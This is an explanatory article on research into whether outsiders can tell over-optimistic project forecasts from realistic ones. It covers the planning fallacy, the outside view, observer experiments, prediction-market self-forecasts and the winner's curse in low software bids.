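# Can experts tell optimistic forecasts from realistic ones, and can they find missing steps in a plan?

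## What does it mean to tell an optimistic forecast from a realistic one?

A project forecast states when a piece of work will end, what it will cost or what it will achieve. The planner is the person or team that both runs the project and issues the forecast. An outsider is anyone who judges the forecast without running the project, such as a ministry that pays for a railway, a firm that commissions software or a reviewer who scores a grant application. Psychologists and engineers have recorded since the 1970s that planners' forecasts tend to be too favourable. It is a separate question whether outsiders can recognise such forecasts before the outcome is known.

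An outsider judging a plan typically sees a date or a budget and a list of steps that lead to it, but may have to wait years to learn the outcome. It seems plausible that outsiders can reject a wildly optimistic estimate but cannot confirm an accurate one, and that they find it easier to criticise a listed step than to notice a missing one. To test either claim, researchers must first define "optimistic" and "realistic", because people use these words to mean several different things.

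### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 technical report that became a journal article in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience with similar projects that ran late. Their examples were scientists, writers, and engineers forecasting how long power station repairs would take. Wishful thinking explains some of the error, but they noted that the error often persists even when planners are penalized for estimating low. They attributed it to planners focusing on the parts of the present project rather than the record of earlier ones.

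Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, all in the last semester of an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for three submission dates: the most accurate prediction they could give, the date "if everything went as well as it possibly could", and the date if everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

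| What the student assumed | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Students who finished in the predicted time | Correlation of prediction with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 22.6 | 29.7% | .77 |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 28.2 | 10.8% | .73 |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 48.7% | .72 |

The averages cover only the 33 students who submitted. Four others had still not submitted two semesters after the survey, so if anything the averages understate the overrun. More than half of the students missed even the date they had predicted assuming a run of bad luck.

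In another of their studies, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school assignment. On average, 71% of a student's remarks concerned plans for doing the work, 3% concerned possible obstacles, and 1% concerned problems with earlier assignments. Forecasts made this way can be too optimistic and still sincere. But Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, a comment on an article by Lovallo and Kahneman, argues that some planners deliberately make their forecasts too favourable to get ventures started. An outsider cannot tell from the predicted completion date alone whether an overly optimistic forecast is sincere or deliberate.

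### Bias, discrimination and calibration

About 70% of the thesis students' predicted dates were too early, but the forecasts were still a good guide to which of two students would finish first. The correlation between predicted and actual times was .77, where 1 would mean that they rose together in a perfectly straight line and 0 that they had no linear relation. Students who predicted a later finish mostly did finish later.

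Optimistic bias is the average amount by which forecasts are earlier, cheaper or better than the outcomes, here 21.6 days. Adding 21.6 days to every forecast would remove the bias, but the correlation would stay at .77 and individual forecasts would still be wrong, some of them now too late. The worst-case question had much the same effect. It cut the average bias from 21.6 days to 6.9, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days because forecasts that were too long partly offset those that were too short. Buehler and colleagues found the same pattern when they had students connect their past record to a new computer assignment. The average bias almost disappeared, and 60% finished in the predicted time, compared with 29% of students who had no such prompt, but the errors were no smaller.

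An outsider wants discrimination, the ability to tell which forecasts will hold. A high correlation between predictions and outcomes is useful, but it is not quite the same thing. If every student had taken exactly 1.6 times as long as predicted, the correlation would be perfect, but no forecast would have held. An outsider who knew the multiplier could correct every date, but there would be no realistic forecasts to separate from the optimistic ones.

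A more direct measure is to ask people how sure they are of their forecasts. In a study of everyday tasks, Buehler and colleagues had students rate their certainty, from 0 to 100%, that they would finish in the predicted time. For academic projects, the correlation between this certainty and finishing in that time was only .29. In the think-aloud study, it was too small to distinguish from zero. So even with their private knowledge, planners could barely tell which of their own forecasts to trust.

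Those certainty ratings also bear on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The students were poorly calibrated: they were on average 74% certain about their academic projects and finished 37% of them in time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, because someone who gave every one of those projects a 37% chance would have been perfectly calibrated on average but shown no discrimination.

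### False alarms and misses

When an outsider has to give a verdict, there are two ways to be wrong.

| | The forecast is realistic | The forecast is over-optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| **The outsider accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Miss |
| **The outsider rejects it** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A fair test of outsiders needs both forecasts that held and forecasts that were too optimistic, and it needs to count both misses and false alarms. If only the over-optimistic forecasts are counted, an outsider who rejects every forecast gets a perfect score. In the thesis study, 11 of the 37 best guesses held and 26 did not. An outsider who rejected all of them unread, knowing nothing about the students, would have been right 70% of the time and had no misses, but would have raised a false alarm on all 11 forecasts that held.

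The two errors also trade off against each other. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that a fallible judge who wants to catch the few books that will sell spectacularly must also wrongly pick many that will not. Similarly, an outsider who wants to back the rare project that will finish in record time has to accept some others that promise to but will not.

To fill in the table, someone must also decide what counts as realistic. The simplest rule, that a forecast was realistic if the project met it, is unfair to honest planners. A best guess in the exact middle of the possible outcomes will prove too early half the time through bad luck alone, so one late project is weak evidence that its planner was over-optimistic. Overruns across a group are better evidence. If each thesis student had named a date with an even chance of being met, and their luck was independent, the probability of 26 or more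 overruns out of 37 would have been about 1%.

### The outside view

Since the plan is a poor guide to its own reliability, Kahneman and Tversky recommended looking elsewhere. A reference class is a set of similar past projects with known outcomes. To take the outside view is to forecast from those outcomes and to leave aside the details of the plan; a forecast built up from the details takes the inside view. *Inside Outside View*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, has a homely example. Someone who can do a fifth of a job each day expects to need five days. If all of that person's earlier jobs ended just before their deadlines, and this deadline is 30 days off, the outside view gives 30 days. (The entry adds that people now use the term more loosely than this.)

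The best-known case is Kahneman's own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he had everyone write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known this history when he wrote his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. In an earlier account, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, nobody at the meeting disputed that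 Fox's figures were relevant, but the team stopped talking about them.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) connects this with decision makers' general tendency to treat each problem as unique. Some problems nearly are. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of forecasting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, for which there is almost no relevant record. More often, the forecaster must choose among several classes of similar cases. To forecast a new book's sales, for example, they could use all hardcover novels, which are numerous but varied, or the same author's earlier books, which are more similar but very few. Changing the units can also make cases easier to compare. The costs of two unrelated technologies are hard to compare, but it may be easier to compare the percentages by which they went over budget.

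The details of the case still matter, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to weigh them. The forecaster starts from the average of the class and moves towards the expert's estimate for the case at hand, but only as far as such estimates have predictive value. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. The editor thinks he would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. This gives a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. They offered the procedure as a suggestion, before anyone had tested it systematically. Even a well-chosen class shows only roughly where the answer lies. They claimed only that the outside view gives some protection against "completely unrealistic predictions", and Kahneman later called the closeness of Fox's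 figures to the actual outcome a fluke.

### Why rejecting may be easier than confirming

If past outcomes show roughly where the answer lies, they can rule out a forecast far from it but cannot do much to settle whether a closer one is optimistic or realistic.

Suppose, as an invented example, that similar projects took a median of 8 years and that their durations follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the durations form a bell curve. This assumption is convenient because durations cannot fall below zero but can be very long. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5, about two thirds of projects finish in between 4.9 and 13.2 years. The chance that a project finishes within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/8)/0.5), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a claim of 2 years, the chance is Φ(ln(2/8)/0.5) = Φ(−2.77), or about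 0.3%.

| The planner's claim | Chance of holding, spread 0.5 | Chance of holding, spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3% | 18% |
| 7 years | 39% | 46% |
| 10 years | 67% | 56% |

With a spread of 0.5, the outsider can dismiss the 2-year claim and be wrong about three times in a thousand. The claims of 7 and 10 years both fit what the outsider knows, so the outsider can't confidently confirm or reject either. An outsider who requires 90% confidence can reject claims below about 4.2 years and confirm claims above about 15.2 years, but can't judge anything in between. Confirming a claim is therefore possible in principle, but few planners looking for money will offer a date nearly twice as late as the typical outcome.

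Studying the plan closely may reduce uncertainty less than one would hope. Kahneman and Tversky showed that, under standard statistical assumptions, case details that correlate with outcomes at ρ shrink the range of uncertainty to √(1 − ρ²) of its former width. At a correlation of .40, the range keeps 92% of its width. If the central estimate stays at 8 years, the zone of silence would then run from about 4.4 to 14.4 years. Even details as informative as the thesis students' own forecasts, which had a correlation of .77, would leave 64% of the width.

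The spread matters more. A spread of 1.5 might suit a project without close precedent, where about two thirds of outcomes fall between 1.8 and 36 years. The median is the same, but the outsider knows less, so the 2-year claim now has an 18% chance and the outsider can no longer dismiss it. At 90% confidence, the outsider can't dismiss any forecast between about 14 months and 55 years.

An outsider also has to estimate the spread, and people tend to make it too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the true value typically fell outside in more than 25% of cases. The problem was worse where people knew less. Weather forecasters didn't have this problem, probably because they see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the result each time. Outsiders who judge novel projects don't get that practice and feedback,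 so they may reject a bold claim as confidently as if the spread were 0.5 when it is actually nearer 1.5.

The example favours the sceptic by treating the planner's claim as carrying no information. The thesis students who predicted an earlier finish did tend to finish earlier, so some planners who say 2 years have information that supports it. The example also favours the planner, because it leaves out projects that never finish. If 40% of them fail, as Fox estimated for curriculum teams, the chance that the 10-year claim holds drops from 67% to 40%. The claim is then more likely to be wrong than right, even though 10 years is longer than the median for finished projects.

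### The argument from steps

The same asymmetry also arises because a plan works only if every necessary step works. An outsider can refute the plan by finding one necessary step that is impossible or can't fit into the time available, but to confirm it, they have to be satisfied that every necessary step will work.

A plan can be likely to fail even if each step looks safe on its own. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a building that opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather stays normal. Each mishap is unlikely, but at least one may well occur, and people are bad at judging the combined chances by intuition. In a made-up plan with 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of finishing on schedule, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. A reviewer could have good reason to approve each step and still approve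 a plan that will probably run late.

The list may also be incomplete. An omission is a step, cost or cause that the project needs but the plan lacks. Kahneman writes that a succession of divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies held up the textbook, and that the team could not have foreseen any of them. When a step is listed, a reviewer is prompted to ask who will do it, how long it takes and whether it has worked before. When a step is missing, the reviewer has to think of it before asking anything about it. This is the reasoning behind the claim that gaps are harder to notice than flaws.

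A step that looks impossible may have a substitute, so it doesn't necessarily refute a plan. Experienced reviewers may check a plan against a mental list of steps, and might then notice a gap at once. An outsider who takes the outside view, judging a plan by the outcomes of similar past projects, can reject a forecast date without knowing what will go wrong, because those outcomes already reflect delays from problems such as illness and strikes. Judging a forecast and finding a missing step are therefore separate skills.

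Outsiders may not behave as these arguments suggest. If the arithmetic describes them, they should rarely misjudge extreme forecasts but do little better than guessing on moderate ones, and their advantage on extreme forecasts should shrink when the project has no precedent. If the argument from steps is right, reviewers should catch errors in stated steps more often than equally important omissions. Researchers can test this by deleting a step and counting how many reviewers notice. The first prediction could fail if experts know enough to tell the 7-year project from the 10-year one, or if outsiders are so doubtful that they reject bold forecasts that turn out to be right. Such doubt is a real risk, since students whom Buehler and colleagues asked to forecast when other students would finish tended to err towards pessimism.

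## Do outsiders forecast a project better than the people who run it?

In experiments where outsiders and planners forecast the same task, outsiders sometimes gave later dates, but these were not clearly more accurate. Outsiders might be expected to do better because they have a smaller stake in an early finish and haven't just spent time imagining how the work will go. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, gives outsiders more credit than the experiments do. It recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken, and claims that the answer will sound "hideously long" but will be true.

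### Observers of a computer assignment

Buehler and colleagues made the best-known comparison in the last of their five studies. The planners were 41 students who had each predicted when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Another 123 students acted as outsiders, or "observers", three for each planner. All three read the planner's age, sex and academic major, the assignment instructions, the deadline and the planner's prediction. One also read the thoughts the planner had written down while predicting, another read the planner's report of when they had finished similar projects, and the third read both. Each observer then predicted, as accurately as possible, when the planner would finish.

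| | Planners | Observers who read the plans | Observers who read the past record | Observers who read both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Planners who finished in the predicted time | 29.3% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Correlation of prediction with outcome | .60 | .51 | .64 | .59 |
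| Forecasters who mentioned possible future problems | 9.8% | 58.5% | 34.1% | 36.6% |

Planners' forecasts were too optimistic by 1.3 days on average. Observers' forecasts averaged 8.5 days, which was too pessimistic by 1.7 days. The typical error was 1.8 days for planners and 2.7 days for observers, a difference that could be due to chance.

About half of the observers mentioned the planner's past experience in their written thoughts, compared with 2.4% of planners, and observers were about four times as likely as planners to mention future problems. But the planner's past record explains only a little of the observers' pessimism, because even those who read only the planner's hopeful thoughts expected the work to take 8.0 days.

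The students' past record was also misleading in this case. Students with this assignment reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline. Taken literally, that implies an average of roughly 9.5 days here, which is further from the actual average than the observers' forecasts were. The planners finished sooner than their history suggested, and Buehler and colleagues did not know why. They expected observers to make the opposite error, forecasting too early a finish, whenever a planner takes longer than usual. The experiment therefore doesn't show that outsiders are naturally pessimistic.

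### Doubting everyone

The observers disagreed about which planners to doubt. Buehler and colleagues measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone who judges the same case gives the same answer, and about 0 when judges of the same case agree no more than judges of different cases. The correlation was −.05. If some planners had looked unreliable on paper, all three of their observers should have given them especially late dates. Instead, observers added days to planners' forecasts in general, and the number of days depended on who was judging. The three observers had read different material, but it had little effect on their average forecasts. Their general doubt did not identify the 12 of 41 planners who finished when they said they would.

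Yet the observers' forecasts correlated with the outcomes almost as well as the planners' did. They also correlated at .57 to .65 with the planner's prediction, which every observer had read. Observers may simply have started from that prediction and added a few days, so that their forecasts reflected whatever the planner knew.

The deadline may also explain some of the observers' apparent ability to tell which students would take longer. If each observer's forecasts correlated at about .6 with the planner's number, observers of the same planner should have agreed at roughly .6 × .6 = .36 through that number alone, well above the reported −.05. Every observer also knew the deadline, and their average forecast rose from 5.1 days for a one-week deadline to 11.7 days for a two-week one. Raw forecasts that differ this much by deadline can't show zero agreement. The −.05 was therefore probably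 calculated among planners with the same deadline, while the correlations mix the two deadlines. If so, the observers' forecasts were accurate partly because they knew that students with two weeks take longer than students with one. The planners knew more than that, since in the larger study from which these 41 came, their predictions correlated at .66 with their completion times even among students with the same deadline and instructions.

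A better test of outsiders' own insight would hide the planner's forecast from them. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, did this with pairs of students. A coin toss decided which student would do a task and which would watch. The task was either to count 250 sheets of paper into stacks of ten or to find the spelling errors in a one-page story. In half of the pairs, both students first wrote down private estimates of how long the task would take.

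| Median minutes, forecast before the task | Planner's forecast | Observer's forecast | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paper | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Finding spelling errors | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Planners and observers both tended to forecast too little time for the counting and too much for the spelling, and Roy and colleagues found no difference in bias between them. But planners were better at discrimination, meaning that they had some idea whether they would be fast or slow, while observers had none. Planners' forecasts correlated with the actual times at .38 on average, and observers' forecasts at −.06.

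The observers' forecasts did correlate with the planners' own, at .36, so the two students in a pair were picking up some of the same cues, but those cues had no relation to the planner's speed. Other pairs estimated the time only after both students had seen the work, and there planners and observers did equally well, with correlations of .54 and .55. The tasks took only minutes and the planner was a stranger, so a supervisor who has watched someone work for years might do better.

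Roy and colleagues suggest that these observers were no more pessimistic than the planners, while Buehler's were, because the questions differed. Roy and colleagues asked how long the work itself would take. Buehler asked when it would be finished, which also depends on when the person starts and what else they have to do. In the earlier studies that Roy and colleagues review, observers likewise gave later forecasts only when asked for a finishing date. One of those studies, Jørgensen's *Regression models of software development effort estimation accuracy and bias* (2004), found no difference in bias between people who were going to work on a software project and people who were not, but the first group's forecasts were more accurate.

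### Outsiders follow the story they read

A project proposal usually describes how the work will go. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested how such descriptions affect the person who writes them and a stranger who reads them.

Describing a pessimistic scenario had almost no effect on people's predictions of when they would finish. In the first experiment, students described how they would complete a school assignment in a realistic, best-case or worst-case scenario. The worst-case group listed nearly six problems per student, and the realistic group about half a problem per student. When asked afterwards when they would actually finish, the worst-case group said 1.4 days before the deadline and the realistic group said 1.1 days before. Across all the groups, students finished almost exactly on the deadline.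 The students had rated their worst cases as implausible, which might have justified ignoring them, so a later experiment varied plausibility separately from pessimism.

In that experiment, 98 students wrote about completing their income tax returns, which were due on April 30. The researchers told half to describe posting the return on April 2 after everything had gone well, and the other half to describe posting it on April 30 after everything had gone badly. They also told each student whether to make the story plausible or implausible. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story then predicted they would finish 19.5 days before the deadline, compared with 11.9 days for those who wrote an implausible one. Among students who wrote pessimistic stories, plausibility made no reliable difference to the predictions.

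The researchers then gave each story to a new student, who predicted when its writer would actually finish. These observers predicted a finish 21.6 days before the deadline after reading a hopeful story and 6.4 days before it after reading a gloomy one. The stories influenced their predictions even though they had read the writer's instructions and knew that the researchers had dictated the tone and the date. The researchers had assigned the tone at random, so it held no information about the writer.

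Newby-Clark and colleagues learned the actual finishing dates of just over half of the writers.

| Story that the observer read | Observers' forecast, days before deadline | Actual finish, days before deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| Gloomy | 6.1 | 13.4 |

Both groups of observers mostly repeated what they had read. One group was more than nine days too optimistic, and the other was more than seven days too pessimistic. These errors nearly cancel when the groups are combined, with an average forecast of 13.2 days before the deadline and an average finish of 12.1. Judged by that average, the observers would look almost unbiased, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they were able to correct a planner's optimism.

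Newby-Clark and colleagues attribute this difference between planners and observers to motivation, since planners want to finish early and can tell themselves that they will overcome any obstacle. They acknowledge that it could also arise because planners know more about their own circumstances, or because planners wrote the stories while observers only read them. Whichever explanation is right, the result matters to anyone who judges a project by its documents, because planners who want approval rarely submit the pessimistic version.

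### When the outsider knows the work too well

The observers in these experiments were students with no special knowledge of the task. Experience should help outsiders, but it can also lead them to expect too much of others. Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people to estimate how long a novice would need for a task with a mobile phone or with Lego bricks. In Roy and colleagues' account of the study, people who had learned the task underestimated the novice's time and remembered their own first attempt as shorter than it had been. People's own knowledge also consistently contaminates their estimates of what others know, according to *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*.

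If the same thing happens in project review, an experienced reviewer might approve a schedule that they could meet but an inexperienced team could not. Recalling similar work may not help, since the reviewer may misremember how long it took. However, both of Hinds's tasks were short laboratory exercises, and the forecasts were about novices in general. The study shows a bias towards short estimates but does not establish whether experts can tell which novices will be slow.

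### Betting on other people's goals

A prediction market could in principle forecast better than a single observer, because it combines many opinions and rewards traders who correct a mistaken price. On the website Manifold, anyone can post a yes-or-no question, and other users bet on the answer in a play currency called mana. The price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability of "yes". Some users post questions about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday.

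In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 of these "self-markets", in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures. For comparison, they used 6,272 markets about external events, such as elections and technology releases, posted by users who had never asked about themselves. For each market, they rebuilt the price history from the website's order records and compared the last price before trading closed with the outcome.

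| | Self-markets | External markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average final price | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Share in which the answer was "yes" | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Overstatement, all markets | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Overstatement, final price between 20% and 80% | 9.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Miscalibration | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Discrimination | 0.146 | 0.195 |
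| Uncertainty | 0.247 | 0.243 |

The overstatement was largest when traders were unsure. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that events priced at 50% happened 39% of the time in self-markets and 47% of the time in external markets. Part of the difference arose because the two kinds of market attracted different numbers of traders and ended at different prices. When they adjusted for this, self-markets were still 2.2 points more optimistic. When they compared markets posted by the same people, the difference was 1.9 points.

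The last four rows of the table show what kind of error the crowd made. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the price, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the prices and how often the events happened at those prices. Discrimination measures how far the "yes" rate at each price level differs from the overall "yes" rate, and it is zero if events happen equally often at every price. Uncertainty depends only on the overall "yes" rate and equals the discrimination of a perfect forecaster. Self-market prices achieved 59% of the possible discrimination (0.146 out of 0.247), and external prices achieved 80%.

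Correcting the bias would leave discrimination unchanged, as with the thesis students' dates, so it could help only a little. Chen and colleagues fitted a correction to markets that closed before 2025 and applied it to later ones. The correction improved the Brier score of self-markets by 1.5%, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

Final prices also overstate the crowd's foresight, because traders may already have heard how things were going. In the study's later markets, self-market prices had a Brier score of 0.230 one day after opening. A forecaster who gave every self-market the same probability, equal to the past average, would have scored 0.248. So the crowd's early opinion of individual goals reduced the error by only about 7%, compared with about 25% for external markets.

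### How the crowd became too optimistic

About 95% of self-markets opened at the website's default price of 50%, and their average price hardly moved during trading, from 49.8% to 49.4%. External markets opened at almost the same average, 49.4%, but traders brought them down to 42.8%, close to the 41.9% that came true. The default price was too high for both kinds of market, and traders corrected it only in the external ones. Chen and colleagues say that the overstatement in self-markets arose with trading, which is true only relative to external markets at the same price.

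The planners' own bets don't explain this. In self-markets where the planner never traded, observers moved the price 0.7 points towards "yes" during the first day, which is barely distinguishable from zero. In similar external markets, they moved it 4.3 points towards "no", although 38% of the self-markets and 37% of the external markets resolved "yes". Observers seem to have applied something like an outside view to world events but not to strangers' goals.

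Much of the later correction came from the planners, whose orders accounted for 38% of the overall movement towards the right answer in self-markets. Nearly half of that came in the last day. In external markets, the person who had posted the question accounted for 9%. Observers who had dealt with the planner on the website before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side. Trading experience gave observers a small advantage on external markets and no detectable one on self-markets.

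### Why the market and the laboratory disagree

Buehler's observers were too pessimistic, while Manifold's traders were too optimistic. Two thirds of Buehler's observers were shown the planner's record, but traders could also see a planner's earlier goals on their Manifold profile. Among planners with at least three earlier self-markets, prices averaged 41% for the third with the lowest past rate of "yes" outcomes and 54% for the third with the highest. The record did not detectably improve predictions beyond what the price reflected, so a lack of access to it probably doesn't explain the traders' optimism. Traders could not see progress on the current goal unless the planner revealed it. Buehler's observers couldn't see progress either, and those who read only the plans were still too pessimistic, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

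The form of the question may matter more. Buehler's observers had a date to evaluate, which makes it easy to think that the date is too early. A self-market states the goal itself, usually the outcome the planner wants. Traders may then treat the goal as a forecast, much as the readers of the tax stories did. In the 294 markets that named an unwanted outcome, such as a relapse or a missed deadline, prices were only 0.5 points too high. Traders may have been siding with the planner, but unwanted outcomes are also less common, so relying on past frequencies would have lowered prices too.

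Self-markets are also thin. The median one had nine observers and about a quarter of the trading volume of an external market. Yet even among markets with at least 15 observers, self-markets overstated "yes" by 2.3 points more than external markets did. Play money alone can't explain the difference either, because traders priced external events well with the same currency. But it may discourage them from researching a stranger.

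The two results also concern different tasks and outcomes. The students in Buehler's study happened to finish sooner than they usually did, so the observers' forecasts might have looked accurate or even optimistic if the assignment had been harder. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in other areas, in which outsiders predicted people's generosity and exam scores more accurately than the people themselves did.

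The Manifold study cannot show whether outsiders forecast better or worse than planners, because nobody asked the planners for a probability. The planners' first-day orders pushed prices 2.9 points towards "yes" on average, which suggests that they were hopeful too, but those orders don't show how likely they thought success was. Planners also control the outcome and usually report it, so a well-timed late bet could reflect knowledge, extra effort or the power to settle the question. The researchers had not registered their analyses in advance, and they could not separate traders who shared the planner's hopes from traders who knew too little. They suggest experiments that collect forecasts from planners and observers at the same time, and that vary what observers know separately from how much they care about the planner.

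## Can professional buyers and cost reviewers spot a bid or budget that is too low?

There is little sign that professional buyers and cost reviewers can tell from a low price whether the supplier is efficient or mistaken, even though they have advantages that the students and traders of the last section lacked. They see many bids or budgets, lose money when they misjudge one, and can often look up how a supplier's earlier projects went. A supplier's record and a few basic facts about the project predict trouble better than the price does. Buyers also add to the problem by picking low figures, which are more likely to be mistaken.

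### The winner's curse

A buyer who chooses the lowest estimate tends to get one that is too low. This is called the winner's curse, and it can arise even if nobody is optimistic. Suppose five firms bid for a job that would cost any of them 100, and each bids its own estimate of the cost. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Their logarithms form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two thirds of such bids fall between 74 and 135.

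The lowest of five draws from a standard bell curve is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the middle. The lowest bid is therefore typically 100 × e^(−1.163 × 0.3), or about 70.5, roughly 30% below the true cost of 100. The work will cost the winner about 42% more than it expected. The gap grows when there are more bidders or their estimates are more uncertain.

| Number of bidders | Lowest bid's shortfall, spread 0.15 | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.6 |
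|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| 5 | 16% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 21% | 37% | 60% |

A buyer who knew the spread could correct the lowest bid without reading the proposal. But the example is extreme because all five firms have the same costs, so a low bid can only be a mistake, whereas in practice some firms have lower costs than others.

Jørgensen's *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* gives the expected overrun in the mixed case as (1 − ρ × σ_actual/σ_estimated) × (1 − w). Here ρ is the correlation between the firms' estimates and the effort they would actually need, σ_actual and σ_estimated are the spreads of actual and estimated effort, and w is the chosen estimate divided by the average estimate. In his example, ρ is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual effort, and the client picks a bid at half the average. The expected overrun is then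 (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5), or 35%.

That 35% is a share of the average estimate. If the average is 100, the chosen firm has estimated 50 and should expect to need 85, 70% more than it planned. So the firm is probably cheaper than its rivals, but by 15 rather than 50. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the same correction for book sales.

The formula assumes that the firms' estimates are right on average and follow a bell curve. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) also tested the idea by having software professionals estimate a set of tasks and then do them. He found that selection could explain much of the overrun in software projects, and that few software providers were aware of this effect.

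### Failures on a software marketplace

A fixed price makes the firm that bid too low bear the loss, but it may not fully protect the client. Software specifications are rarely complete, so a firm that is losing money can cut quality. Jørgensen looked for this effect in the records of vWorker, a website where clients posted small software jobs and programmers bid for them. The records covered 785,326 projects and 4,791,067 bids between 2001 and 2012.

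Jørgensen's main analysis covered the 111,487 projects that had at least two bidders and a price of at least $100. He counted a project as a failure if the client rated the provider 3 or lower out of 10, or if the project was cancelled after a dispute. By that definition, 28% failed. He then estimated how the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) changed with the chosen bid's price and the provider's record.

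| Difference in the chosen bid, other things equal | Change in the odds of failure | Failure rate, starting from 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Price 25% below the average bid, not equal to it | +9% | 30% |
| Provider failed on 15% of earlier projects, not 5% | +33% | 34% |
| Earlier clients' average rating between 8.0 and 9.77, not higher | +44% | 36% |

Among providers with equally good records, a low price only weakly predicted failure. The provider's record predicted it better, but still not very well. Given one failed and one successful project picked at random, Jørgensen's model, which used both price and record, would rate the failed one as riskier about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Adding the client's history of failed projects raised the figure to about 70%, so some of the risk came from the client.

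The clients chose the lowest bid in only 24% of projects, but in 32% they chose one at least 25% below the average. Those who paid least relative to the average bid also tended to hire providers with worse records, even though the website displayed those records next to the bids. In the quarter of projects where clients focused most on price, the chosen providers had failed on 14% of their earlier projects, compared with 11% in the quarter where clients focused least on price. Projects whose providers had records typical of the most price-focused quarter failed 30% of the time, compared with 22% for records typical of the least price-focused quarter.

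These results don't show what the clients believed. Someone with a $100 job might recognise a risky bid and accept it anyway because it is cheap. Clients may also have rejected the most obviously mistaken bids, so the low bids they accepted could be safer than low bids in general. The study therefore can't tell us how often clients fail to spot a bid that is too low. It does show that, even after clients had screened the bids, the low ones they accepted were somewhat riskier than average-priced ones.

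Clients who look for low prices might also be worse at running projects, which could explain the failures. Jørgensen checked this by adding each client's past failure rate to the model, and the effects of price and record hardly changed. The effects were also similar among the largest 10% of projects, but no job on the site cost more than $30,000.

### What a low price means

A low price is hard to interpret because it can come from different kinds of firms. On vWorker, bidders' prices had zero correlation with their past records, both across all projects and on average within ten projects that had more than 100 bidders each. In an earlier study of experienced developers who did the same maintenance tasks, Jørgensen found that more skilled developers tended to give lower estimates.

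Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* describes a third study, with contrasting results, in which researchers invited 35 software firms to bid for one project. Firms with relevant experience bid on average 60% more than firms without it. Firms that had taken part while the client was still working out the requirements bid 70% more than those that joined later. A firm that knows less about a job may overlook tasks and bid low, and a buyer could mistake the low bid for efficiency.

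The researchers hired four of the firms to build the same software. They chose one mainly on price, two on a mix of price and competence, and one mainly on competence. The first three overran their cost estimates by 130% to 174%, and the last by 15%. Four firms are too few to show that choosing on competence reliably avoids over-optimism. The firm chosen mainly on competence charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest firm hired, so a client could have recognised that the cheapest bid was unrealistic and still preferred it. However, the cheapest firm delivered the poorest software, and lower bidders needed more of the client's time for support and supervision.

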